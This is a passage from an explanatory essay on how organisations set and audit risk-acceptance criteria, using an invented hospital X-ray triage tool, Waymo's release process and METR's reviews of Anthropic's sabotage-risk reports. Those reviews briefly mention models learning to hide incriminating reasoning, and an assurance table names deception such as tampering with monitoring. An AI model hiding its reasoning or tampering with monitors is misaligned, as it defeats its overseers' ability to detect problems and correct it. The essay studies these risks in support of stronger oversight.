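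The second premise fails when risk moves from some people to others. The harm rises from 0.05 to 0.12 a year for patients X-rayed on portable machines, while it falls from 1.95 to 0.28 for patients X-rayed on other machines. "Globally" means that only the total matters. A similar principle, "globally at least equivalent", explicitly allows one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much.

Applying the rule to each group separately would protect the portable-machine patients. But it would also make the hospital group reject a tool that prevents 1.6 serious harms a year because it adds 0.07 a year, or about one every 14 years, for some patients. With enough subgroups, almost any change makes at least one of them worse off. A more sensible rule would require the organisation to look for a way to remove or reduce a group's loss before accepting it. If the organisation finds an easy way, such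 as reading portable images first, it has no good reason to accept the loss.

### Benefit against risk

Doctors give treatments with serious side effects when patients stand to gain more than they risk. A sick person is in danger with or without treatment, so doctors consider whether the patient will do better with it. Because this standard weighs benefits as well as risks, a device that is riskier than its predecessor may still be acceptable if it does more good.

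EU medical device rules require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. The requirement doesn't mention cost, and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the long dispute this caused. The main standard for managing device risks, ISO 14971, had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a later clarification left no room for "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

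Money spent on one precaution is not available for another. On the strict reading, which excludes cost, the hospital group would have to hire the second reader whatever the price, and perhaps a third after that, even if an extra radiologist at night would save more patients. Excluding cost has some merit, since manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate it. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, with the costs and benefits stated openly, which seems better than a rule that encourages people to hide their reasons.

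Weighing benefit against risk also works best when both fall on the same person. A surgical patient takes the risk, gets the benefit and can refuse. With the X-ray tool, patients whose images move up the queue benefit while others wait, and nobody asks for their consent. An assessor can address this by weighing benefit against risk separately for each group. The result is unfavourable for patients X-rayed on portable machines, because the tool increases their risk and gives them no obvious benefit.

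### Absence of unreasonable risk

Makers of automated vehicles usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* how the driverless taxi company Waymo uses this definition, which comes from vehicle safety standards and has a basis in US federal law. They argue that safety cannot mean zero risk, because no activity is free of risk. Society still has to agree on what level of risk is safe enough.

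ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition is nearly circular, because it identifies unacceptable risks as those society would judge unacceptable, and it gives companies no method for determining which risks those are.

Favarò and colleagues make the idea more practical by requiring explicit acceptance criteria (Waymo now applies twelve) and a validation target for each. A criterion states an acceptable level of risk, and developers can use the target to argue that they have met it. For example, the hospital group might set a criterion of no more than 0.5 serious harms a year. If 1% of missed patients are seriously harmed, the tool can miss no more than 5% of the 1,000 urgent images. In a test of 1,000 urgent images, the validation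 target would be at most 38 misses, the largest number for which the 95% upper bound on the miss rate stays below 5%. The tool missed 30, so it would pass. This target depends on the 1% estimate being accurate, and someone still has to justify accepting 0.5 serious harms a year.

Favarò and colleagues also separate criteria for individual events from criteria for totals. A car that rarely crashes can still do something in one situation that no careful driver would do. Likewise, radiologists might tolerate a tool that misses some faint collapses but not one that misses a collapse any trainee would see, even if both tools missed the same number each year.

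They also ask whether the vehicle started a dangerous situation or responded to one that somebody else started. Roughly the same distinction applies in the hospital. The tool fails to help a patient if it misses an image that would have waited in the queue anyway, but it creates a new danger if portable images lose the priority they had before it was introduced. Many people would judge the second more harshly, although both count equally in a total of 0.4 harms a year.

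### Five criteria, one tool

Here is how the criteria apply to the X-ray tool:

| Criterion | The tool as a whole | Portable-machine patients | The second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Passes for the average patient but fails for urgent ones | Fails | Needed if nothing else brings the risk below the limit |
| ALARP | Fails until the group has adopted every reasonable measure | Fails while the cheap alternative is untried | Depends on how severe the harms are |
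| No worse than before | Passes | Fails | Needed only if each group must pass |
| Benefit against risk | Probably passes | Probably fails | Required if cost does not count |
| No unreasonable risk | Passes at 0.5 harms a year | Depends on whether they have their own criterion | Depends on that criterion |

A group that chose its criterion after seeing these results could get whichever decision it wanted. That is a good reason to set the criterion before the risk assessment starts.

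The criteria can be combined, as in HSE's framework, which sets a limit based on individual rights at the top, compares costs and benefits below it, and uses good current practice as a guide throughout. For the X-ray tool, a reasonable rule would be that total harm must fall, no group's risk may rise if the increase can be prevented at a proportionate cost, and managers must separately approve any remaining increase. The tool is not yet acceptable under this rule, but reading portable images first might be enough to make it so.

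### The legal test in Article 9(5)

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put their name on them, to take measures such that the residual risk "associated with each hazard", as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". This wording is from the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

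Residual risk needs a limit for each hazard and a limit for the total. If a provider accepted up to 0.1 serious harms a year from each hazard, a system with 30 hazards could meet the limit on every one and still cause three serious harms a year. A limit on the total alone could allow one hazard that nobody should accept.

The result also depends on how the provider divides up the hazards. If the X-ray vendor lists "missed urgent image" as a single hazard, the 0.4 harms a year include those to portable-machine patients, and nobody has to assess that group's risk separately. If the vendor lists misses on portable machines separately, it has to judge the 0.12 by itself. An auditor should therefore check whether the vendor has merged hazards that affect different people. Article 9 requires providers to consider effects on children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but it does not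 require the risk to each group to be acceptable.

The Act leaves "acceptable" largely undefined, as van Lier and colleagues point out. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted providers to weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. The adopted paragraph includes neither requirement. It requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", but an earlier paragraph limits the whole article to risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate through design or technical information. A provider could argue that "reasonably" lets it consider cost, and a regulator could answer that only technical feasibility counts.

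The vendor's duty may not cover the second reader, because the hospital group would employ that person. The vendor might meet its duty by redesigning what it reasonably can, telling customers that the tool misses 12% of urgent portable images, and training their staff. But Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so the vendor could not choose its pass mark after seeing the 30 misses.

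European standards are supposed to add detail. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are mainly responsible for them, and providers can use them in conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected these standards to strongly influence everyday decisions about acceptable risk. They also found the Commission's definition of "state of the art" so vague that it was unclear whether standards had to reflect current practice or would determine it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that further guidance is needed.

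A technical standard can specify how to estimate a risk and record a decision. But deciding how many injured patients are too many is a value judgment, and engineers on a committee have no special authority to make it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators and affected people to take part. Where no standard supplies a criterion, a provider has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

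### Frontier models and capability thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code calls for acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes after the assessment, such as new capabilities, and for weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out everything the model could do. It must also allow for users who bypass or disable the safeguards.

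Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on a test of hacking ability, and it scores 45. Without a margin, the developer would release it. If better prompting later added eight points, the model would be over the threshold without any retraining. With a ten-point margin, the developer would have had to act at 40.

In this example, the developer measures an ability rather than a risk. Most frontier developers do the same, for understandable reasons. A company can test in a few weeks whether a model finds software flaws, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and expert estimates vary widely. A threshold for ability also gives staff a definite point at which they must act, whereas they might argue indefinitely about whether a model had passed a limit such as "one catastrophe in 10,000 years".

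Capability thresholds neglect who uses a model and how, and they make it harder to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers who rely on them no longer tie safeguards directly to particular harms. The thresholds also suit some harms badly. For example, a model can discriminate against job applicants without being capable enough to reach a threshold.

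Companies also use the thresholds differently. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues examined, reaching some of Meta's thresholds would stop a release or further development, whereas reaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggered stricter safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out the safety margin and rarely explain how they would judge the total risk. Developers usually assess cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers one by one, but separate limits are not enough to keep the total risk low. Suppose, for illustration, that a company accepts a 0.5% annual chance of catastrophe from each of four dangers. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% a year. If five companies do the same, it is almost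 10%, even though every company has kept to its own limits.

Since different kinds of harm have no common unit, a developer could set a limit for each kind and count every pathway to that harm. It could also state whether one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release, which Ziosi and colleagues say is still unclear. Until developers do this, a capability threshold is useful as a warning but is a poor criterion for accepting risk, because a model that stays below it may be dangerous in a way the test did not measure.

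### What people accept and what is justified

Van Lier and colleagues argue that a company can't justify a product's risks by showing that people accept the product. They follow the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may accept a technology because they know little about its risks or have no alternative, so even millions of users are weak evidence that a product's risks are justified.

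The public can also want strict control of a risk that is statistically low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licences for companies that offer such activities. HSE recalls that the public supported the proposal, even though the record showed a low risk of death and Britain normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. HSE attributes this support to society's expectation of a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people. On that view, the public was judging who had imposed the risk on whom rather than miscalculating it.

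Suppose two hospitals share their radiologists, but only the first uses a sorting tool. Serious harms at the first hospital fall from 2 to 0.3 a year. At the second, they rise from zero to 0.1, because its images now wait while radiologists deal with flagged images from the first. The total falls from 2 to 0.4. Now suppose both hospitals use the tool and the total falls by the same amount, but every patient has the same chance of gaining or losing. Most people would probably find the second arrangement easier to accept because the risk is distributed equally, even though the total harm is the same.

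A defender of the first arrangement could say that it hurts fewer people, so someone who didn't know which hospital they would need should choose it. That reply is strong if people are equally likely to need either hospital, but much weaker if the second hospital serves a poor district whose residents rarely go to the first. Those residents would bear the risk year after year and get nothing for it. A majority of all patients might vote for the arrangement, but most of those votes would come from people who gain by it.

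It can still be acceptable for some people to bear a risk for the benefit of others. Fast-moving ambulances endanger pedestrians, and few people would ban them. But pedestrians may need an ambulance one day, drivers have to take care, and an injured pedestrian can claim compensation. HSE's limits reflect a similar idea, since they are ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them in society's interest than for workers.

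Van Lier and colleagues consider a residual risk acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Limiting it involves considering probability and severity, as well as how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be undone. A frequent but easily repaired failure may therefore be more acceptable than a rare and permanent one. To justify the risk, an organisation has to consider who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. It also has to revise its judgement when the facts change. In their example, playground equipment that used to be safe burns children as summers get hotter.

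These conditions do not produce a number, and two honest people could apply them and disagree. But they do show what is missing from the hospital group's favourable total. Patients who need a portable machine are often too ill to move, and most will never know that the tool exists, so their lack of complaints means very little. The group could ask former patients and their families about the new reading order, but it would also have to explain to them why it had not simply kept portable images at the front of the queue.

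## Who accepts the risk and on what conditions

Somebody has to apply the criterion and answer for the result. For the invented X-ray tool, the vendor argues that the tool is acceptably safe, and an auditor judges whether the evidence and reasoning support that claim. The risk owner, here the hospital group's medical director, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The director can restrict the tool, hire radiologists or switch it off.

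A risk owner needs powers like these. A project manager who can sign the form but can't hire anyone can only accept the tool as it is or refuse it, and refusing is hard after months of work. The medical director may also accept a risk against the auditor's advice, but should then write down why.

### Why the auditor should not accept the risk

An auditor who accepts a risk gains a stake in having been right, which accountants call a self-review threat. For example, an auditor who approved the X-ray tool in January might find a year later that radiologists often missed the four-hour limit at night. Reporting this would mean admitting that the approval may have been a mistake.

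Accepting a risk also raises questions on which an auditor has no special authority. Judging whether 1,000 test images support a miss rate below 4% requires statistical and clinical knowledge, but whether shorter waits justify that rate is a decision about other people's health. If the auditor answers both questions, a reader of the approval can't tell whether the auditor found the evidence strong, or found it weak but thought the benefits justified the risk.

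A regulator that grants approval is better described as a second risk owner, acting for the public, than as an independent auditor. Nuclear and aviation regulators assess safety arguments and also grant approval, and they have public authority to decide which risks other people may face. But a regulator that approved an aircraft has a reason to hope that a crash had some cause other than the design. Many countries therefore have a separate body to investigate crashes. A regulator's approval also doesn't relieve the operator of its own duty to keep people safe.

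Certification bodies confirm only that a product meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires them to give the final decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation. If the requirement is at most 38 misses in 1,000 test images, that person doesn't have to weigh the risk. But if the requirement is that the residual risk be "acceptable", the certifier has to rely on the provider's judgement or use its own, and using its own comes close to accepting the risk.

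A veto for the auditor is easier to reconcile with independence than the power to put a tool into use. If the hospital group required a favourable audit before any tool went into use, the auditor could stop the X-ray tool but could not put it into use. However, the vendor would have more reason to pressure the auditor.

### How Waymo approves a release

The driverless taxi company Waymo applies twelve criteria when deciding whether to deploy a new configuration of its driving system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, sets them out.

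Some criteria concern how the vehicle drives. Waymo compares how its software handles conflicts started by other road users with how a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver would handle them. It also compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity, and counts improper stops, which can delay other vehicles or contribute to collisions. Other criteria concern the engineers' work, such as whether they have completed the safety analyses and dealt with every bug in scope.

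Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation cycle and decides on the release afterwards. It is the risk owner because it is accountable for that decision.

The board combines the twelve results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can currently calculate a full numerical total for so many different sources of harm. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single failing indicator rarely decides the outcome, though single events have blocked deployments.

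Not combining the harms into a single total makes sense when they have no common unit, but it leaves the board a lot of discretion. Even someone who knew every target and every result could not predict whether the board would approve a release that missed one target, and the paper does not give the targets. If the board recorded its reasons each time it accepted a miss, a later auditor could at least check whether it treated similar misses alike.

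The board can also approve the software with limits. It can exclude driving conditions such as denser fog, release the software to the fleet in phases, cap the fleet's total mileage and decide how much of that mileage each city gets. Suppose the software causes one serious injury every 10 million miles. A cap of 2 million miles keeps the expected number of injuries at 0.2 while Waymo learns how the software behaves, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars. Excluding dense fog, by contrast, can lower the risk of each mile.

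Waymo separates some of the roles. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the release process lead the team that writes its safety case, and another reviewer checks the work for bias. The team still has to both explain the process and look for its weaknesses, and all these people are internal to the company.

### The audit of Waymo's safety case programme

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read the policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, and they interviewed staff to check that people followed those policies. According to Waymo, the programme follows all the guidance in an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and satisfies ISO 15026-2, the assurance case standard. TÜV SÜD also audited the programme through which human agents give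 the cars information about confusing situations, and watched it operate on site for several days.

Waymo is the source of both the description of the release process and the account of the audit. Its announcement quotes the auditor's director of mobility, Bijoy Bhaskaran, on "procedural rigor and implementation evidence" and the value of independent confirmation. He gives no specific finding, exception or limit on the audit's scope, so readers of the announcement have to rely on Waymo for the audit's result.

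Even a detailed report from TÜV SÜD on the programme would not establish that a particular car is safe. ISO 15026-2 covers only the structure of an assurance case, so Waymo could satisfy it and still set too loose a collision target, or rely on a simulation that underestimates collisions with cyclists. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy*, a summary of its twelve criteria, that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. An auditor can therefore check the programme against published standards but has no agreed standard for the release decision.

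A programme audit is still useful for a company that keeps changing its software, because the same procedures apply to releases that no outsider will examine. To judge one release, an auditor would need its targets, its test results and the board's reasons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed arguments about the risk from particular models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is low, and gives METR confidential material to check those arguments.

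The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had given adequate information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, but it found significant issues with the information and the analysis. For example, Anthropic had not explained how it assessed the complexity of the sabotage required for two of the nine pathways to harm.

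METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR wanted to check the other answers with employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company.

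A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing and that the process did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The two organizations had only an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information. Putting that limit in writing would be safer for an auditor with less favorable findings.

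An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, so Anthropic's report evidently improved. But an auditor that keeps suggesting improvements gradually becomes a co-author and ends up judging its own suggestions. METR reduced this problem in 2026 by publishing one review of each report as it first received it and another of the revised version, and it recommended that readers use the review of the original version.

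In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it cannot have justified the release. It is also weak evidence about catastrophes, because even a dangerous model might cause them very rarely.

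METR's May 2026 review examined another part of Anthropic's argument, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

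### True conclusions and justified ones

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A conclusion can be true without being justified, since justification requires evidence and reasoning that give good enough grounds to believe it.

The same thing could happen with the X-ray tool. The vendor might ask 16 radiologists, chosen at random from a much larger group, whether they have found an urgent image that the tool missed. Fifteen say no, one doesn't answer, and the vendor reports that none of the 16 found a miss. On the vendor's count, the 95% upper bound on the share of radiologists who have found one is about 17%. If the missing answer would have been yes, the bound is about 26%. The survey therefore doesn't show that very few radiologists have found a miss, though that may be true.

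A bad argument for a true conclusion still matters because the developer is likely to use it again. A survey too weak to reveal a dangerous model will produce the same reassuring result for the next model, even if that model is dangerous. If the auditor's evidence supports the conclusion, the risk owner can accept the risk on that basis, but should record that evidence as the reason and return the original case to the developer for correction.

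A justified conclusion can also be false. Even if a vendor does everything right, a 95% bound will sometimes lie below the true miss rate. A medical director who relied on good evidence is less at fault than one who relied on a bad survey, even if a patient was injured only in the first case.

### Levels of assurance

The value of an auditor's agreement depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. Limited assurance means they found nothing to suggest that a statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance means they have enough evidence to say that in their opinion it is right, though some chance of error remains. For the hospital's four-hour limit, asking a few radiologists would support limited assurance at most. Reasonable assurance would require records of reading times and tests at night.

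In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
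| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

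In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as a baseline, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They conceded that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties don't trust each other at all, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

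The assurance level describes confidence in an audit's finding, whether good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertises "an AAL-3 audit" without giving the conclusion has not told its customers whether its safeguards are good.

A single assurance level can also hide differences within an audit. METR's first review of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, because METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, and one interview is closer to AAL-1. Auditors would be clearer if they gave a level for each main claim.

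### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The audited company usually pays for the audit. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a developer has a reason to avoid findings that might end the contract, even if nobody mentions it. Rules against tying the fee to the result prevent outright bribery but don't remove this reason.

A developer's freedom to choose its auditor may matter as much as the fact that it pays the auditor. If each of five honest auditors independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious flaw, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could get preliminary opinions from all five and hire the most favourable would often get a clean report without corrupting any of them.

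Auditors do have a reputation to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The example also shows the weakness of relying on reputation, since the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

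Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a set period before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. A regulator could, for instance, assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, though it would need enough expertise to choose them well.

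Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors have the safeguard of reporting directly to the board, so their findings reach the risk owner without passing through managers who want to release the product. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models asks companies to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. A company can also combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists, which keeps sensitive material in fewer hands than full outsourcing but raises more doubts about independence.

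For the X-ray tool, the hospital group should choose the auditor even if the vendor pays part of the fee. The managers who proposed the tool should not take part in the choice, because they may want a favourable report as much as the vendor does.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, such as software for screening job applicants, carry out the conformity assessment themselves by checking their own documents and quality management. Biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated for the purpose, unless the provider has applied the relevant European standards. AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, generally goes through the procedure for that product.

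These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In a self-assessment, the provider makes the assurance case, judges it and accepts the residual risk. This costs little, and nobody knows the system better, but a mistaken assumption can pass through all three steps because the same people hold it. A notified body adds an outside assessment, though the provider normally chooses and pays the body. In both cases the provider signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it, so the notified body does not become the risk owner.

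A certificate for the X-ray tool would not settle the hospital group's decision either, because the assessment would cover the tool as the vendor sells it, not its use on the group's own portable machines and patients, or during its night shifts.

### Laws on outside audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

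Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

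*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the developer sets the thresholds in it, so full compliance may still permit too much risk. No state official has to approve the risk, so the developer remains the risk owner. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive only a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to see the unredacted report from an AAL-3 audit.

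Other states have not gone as far. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators later removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two California laws from September 2026, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, that law's independence rules bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing.

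The other California law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, but it does not require anyone to hire one. If a developer's system harms somebody and the case goes to court, the developer's audit is relevant but not conclusive, so buying an audit does not transfer the developer's responsibility to the auditor.

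At the federal level, there are only voluntary commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

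### The hospital's conditional acceptance

The hospital group's auditor concludes that the evidence supports using the tool for images from fixed machines, where it missed 18 of 900 urgent images, but not for images from portable ones. The medical director accepts it for fixed-machine images only and tells radiologists to keep reading portable images first. The invented figures are:

| Patients | Basis | Serious harms a year |
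|---|---|---|
| X-rayed on fixed machines | 900 urgent images × 2% missed × 1% harmed | 0.18 |
| X-rayed on portable machines | Rate before the tool, with portable images read first | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.23 |

This is better than the 0.4 a year for the unrestricted tool, but that figure used an upper bound on the miss rate. With the upper bound for fixed machines, about 3%, the new total is 0.32. Patients X-rayed on portable machines are no worse off than before, and the harm to other patients falls from 1.95 a year.

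The total still depends on the four-hour rule. If the rule does not help and 5% of missed patients come to serious harm, the total is 0.95, well over the earlier example criterion of 0.5. The director therefore allows the tool to be used only if staff keep to the four-hour limit at night.

The restriction also puts portable images ahead of flagged ones, an order nobody has tested. A patient with a flagged collapsed lung may now wait behind several routine portable X-rays, and the 0.18 figure leaves out any harm from that wait. Before the director signs, the auditor should use the hospital's records from some busy days to work out how long flagged images would have waited in the new order.

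A phased start, like Waymo's, would limit the damage if the tool failed in daily use. But it would also keep some patients in the present queue for longer, and that queue is more dangerous than the tool is expected to be. If one hospital with a fifth of the patients used the tool for three months before the others, the delay elsewhere would cause about 0.8 × (1.95 − 0.18) × 0.25, or 0.35, additional serious harms. A three-week delay would cause about 0.08 and might be long enough to reveal a gross fault, so the director chooses three weeks.

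Each condition needs a way to enforce it:

| Condition | How the group enforces it |
|---|---|
| Only adult images from fixed machines reach the tool | The queue software blocks all others |
| Portable images go ahead of flagged ones | The order is built into the queue software |
| Radiologists read at least 95% of night-time images within four hours | A named manager checks the reading times and can switch the tool off |
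| The tool runs only in the tested version, with the tested settings | Technicians compare the hashes after every update |
| One hospital uses the tool for the first three weeks | The other hospitals get access only when the director signs again |

The signed record also lists the remaining doubts. The largest concerns the estimate that 1% of missed patients are seriously harmed, which nobody has yet checked against medical records. If the auditor advised waiting for that check and the director went ahead because the current queue was harming patients, the record includes both the advice and the director's reason, along with the date the acceptance expires.

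## Monitoring and the end of an acceptance

The medical director's acceptance of the invented X-ray tool has an expiry date, but it ends sooner if any of its validity conditions stops being true. The director wrote some of these conditions, such as the four-hour limit at night, into the signed record. Others are assumptions in the assurance case, such as the estimate that 1% of missed patients come to serious harm.

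### Three ways an acceptance ends

The system may change. If the vendor retrains the model, the test on 900 urgent images from fixed machines applies to a version the hospitals no longer use.

The operating context may change too. A bad winter, for example, might add so many portable images to the queue that flagged images wait behind them for hours.

New evidence may also show that the case was wrong from the start. Suppose medical records show that 4% of missed patients come to serious harm. The expected harm from fixed-machine images is then 900 × 2% × 4% = 0.72 a year, four times the figure the director accepted, although nothing in the hospitals has changed.

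An error in the original case takes more work to correct than a later change. After a software update, staff need to check only the patients X-rayed since the update. If the case was wrong from the start, every patient has faced more risk than the director agreed to, and the group has to review all the records. Anthropic disclosed a long-standing gap of this kind in August 2026. Its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

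### From assumptions to indicators

People tend to miss a failed assumption unless someone is watching for it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore makes safety performance indicators mandatory. Each indicator has a metric and a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on how the two compare. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes their purpose as detecting controls that may work less well in use than planned. Radiologists' average satisfaction with the X-ray tool would not qualify, because no score would show that a claim in the case was false.

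Counting injuries is a slow way to monitor a harm this rare. Even if serious harms occurred at five times the expected rate of 0.23 a year, almost a third of years would have none. Leveson has proposed a programme to find leading indicators, which warn of an accident before it happens, by starting from the assumptions behind engineering and management decisions. The table applies this approach to the X-ray tool, using invented values.

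| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses 2% of urgent fixed-machine images | Misses in each quarter | 7 | A radiologist examines the missed images |
| | | 11 | The group restricts the tool |
| Radiologists keep to the four-hour limit at night | Share of night-time images read on time each week | Below 95% | The manager brings in another radiologist or switches the tool off |
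| The software is the tested version | Hashes after every update | Any difference | Technicians restore the tested version |
| 1% of missed patients come to serious harm | Medical records of every missed patient | One serious harm | Doctors review the estimate |
| Flagged images wait only briefly behind portable ones | Waiting time of each flagged image | More than 30 minutes, twice in a week | The director reviews the reading order |

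### Choosing a trigger value

The hospitals take 900 urgent fixed-machine images a year, or 225 a quarter. At a miss rate of 2%, the group expects 4.5 misses a quarter. In one invented quarter it finds 11. If the rate were still 2%, the chance of 11 or more would be

Σ C(225, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to 225

which is about 0.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation.

However, the result does not prove that anything has changed. The original test found 18 misses in 900 images, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%. At that rate, a quarter would have 11 or more misses about 8% of the time, so the tool may always have been somewhat worse than the test suggested.

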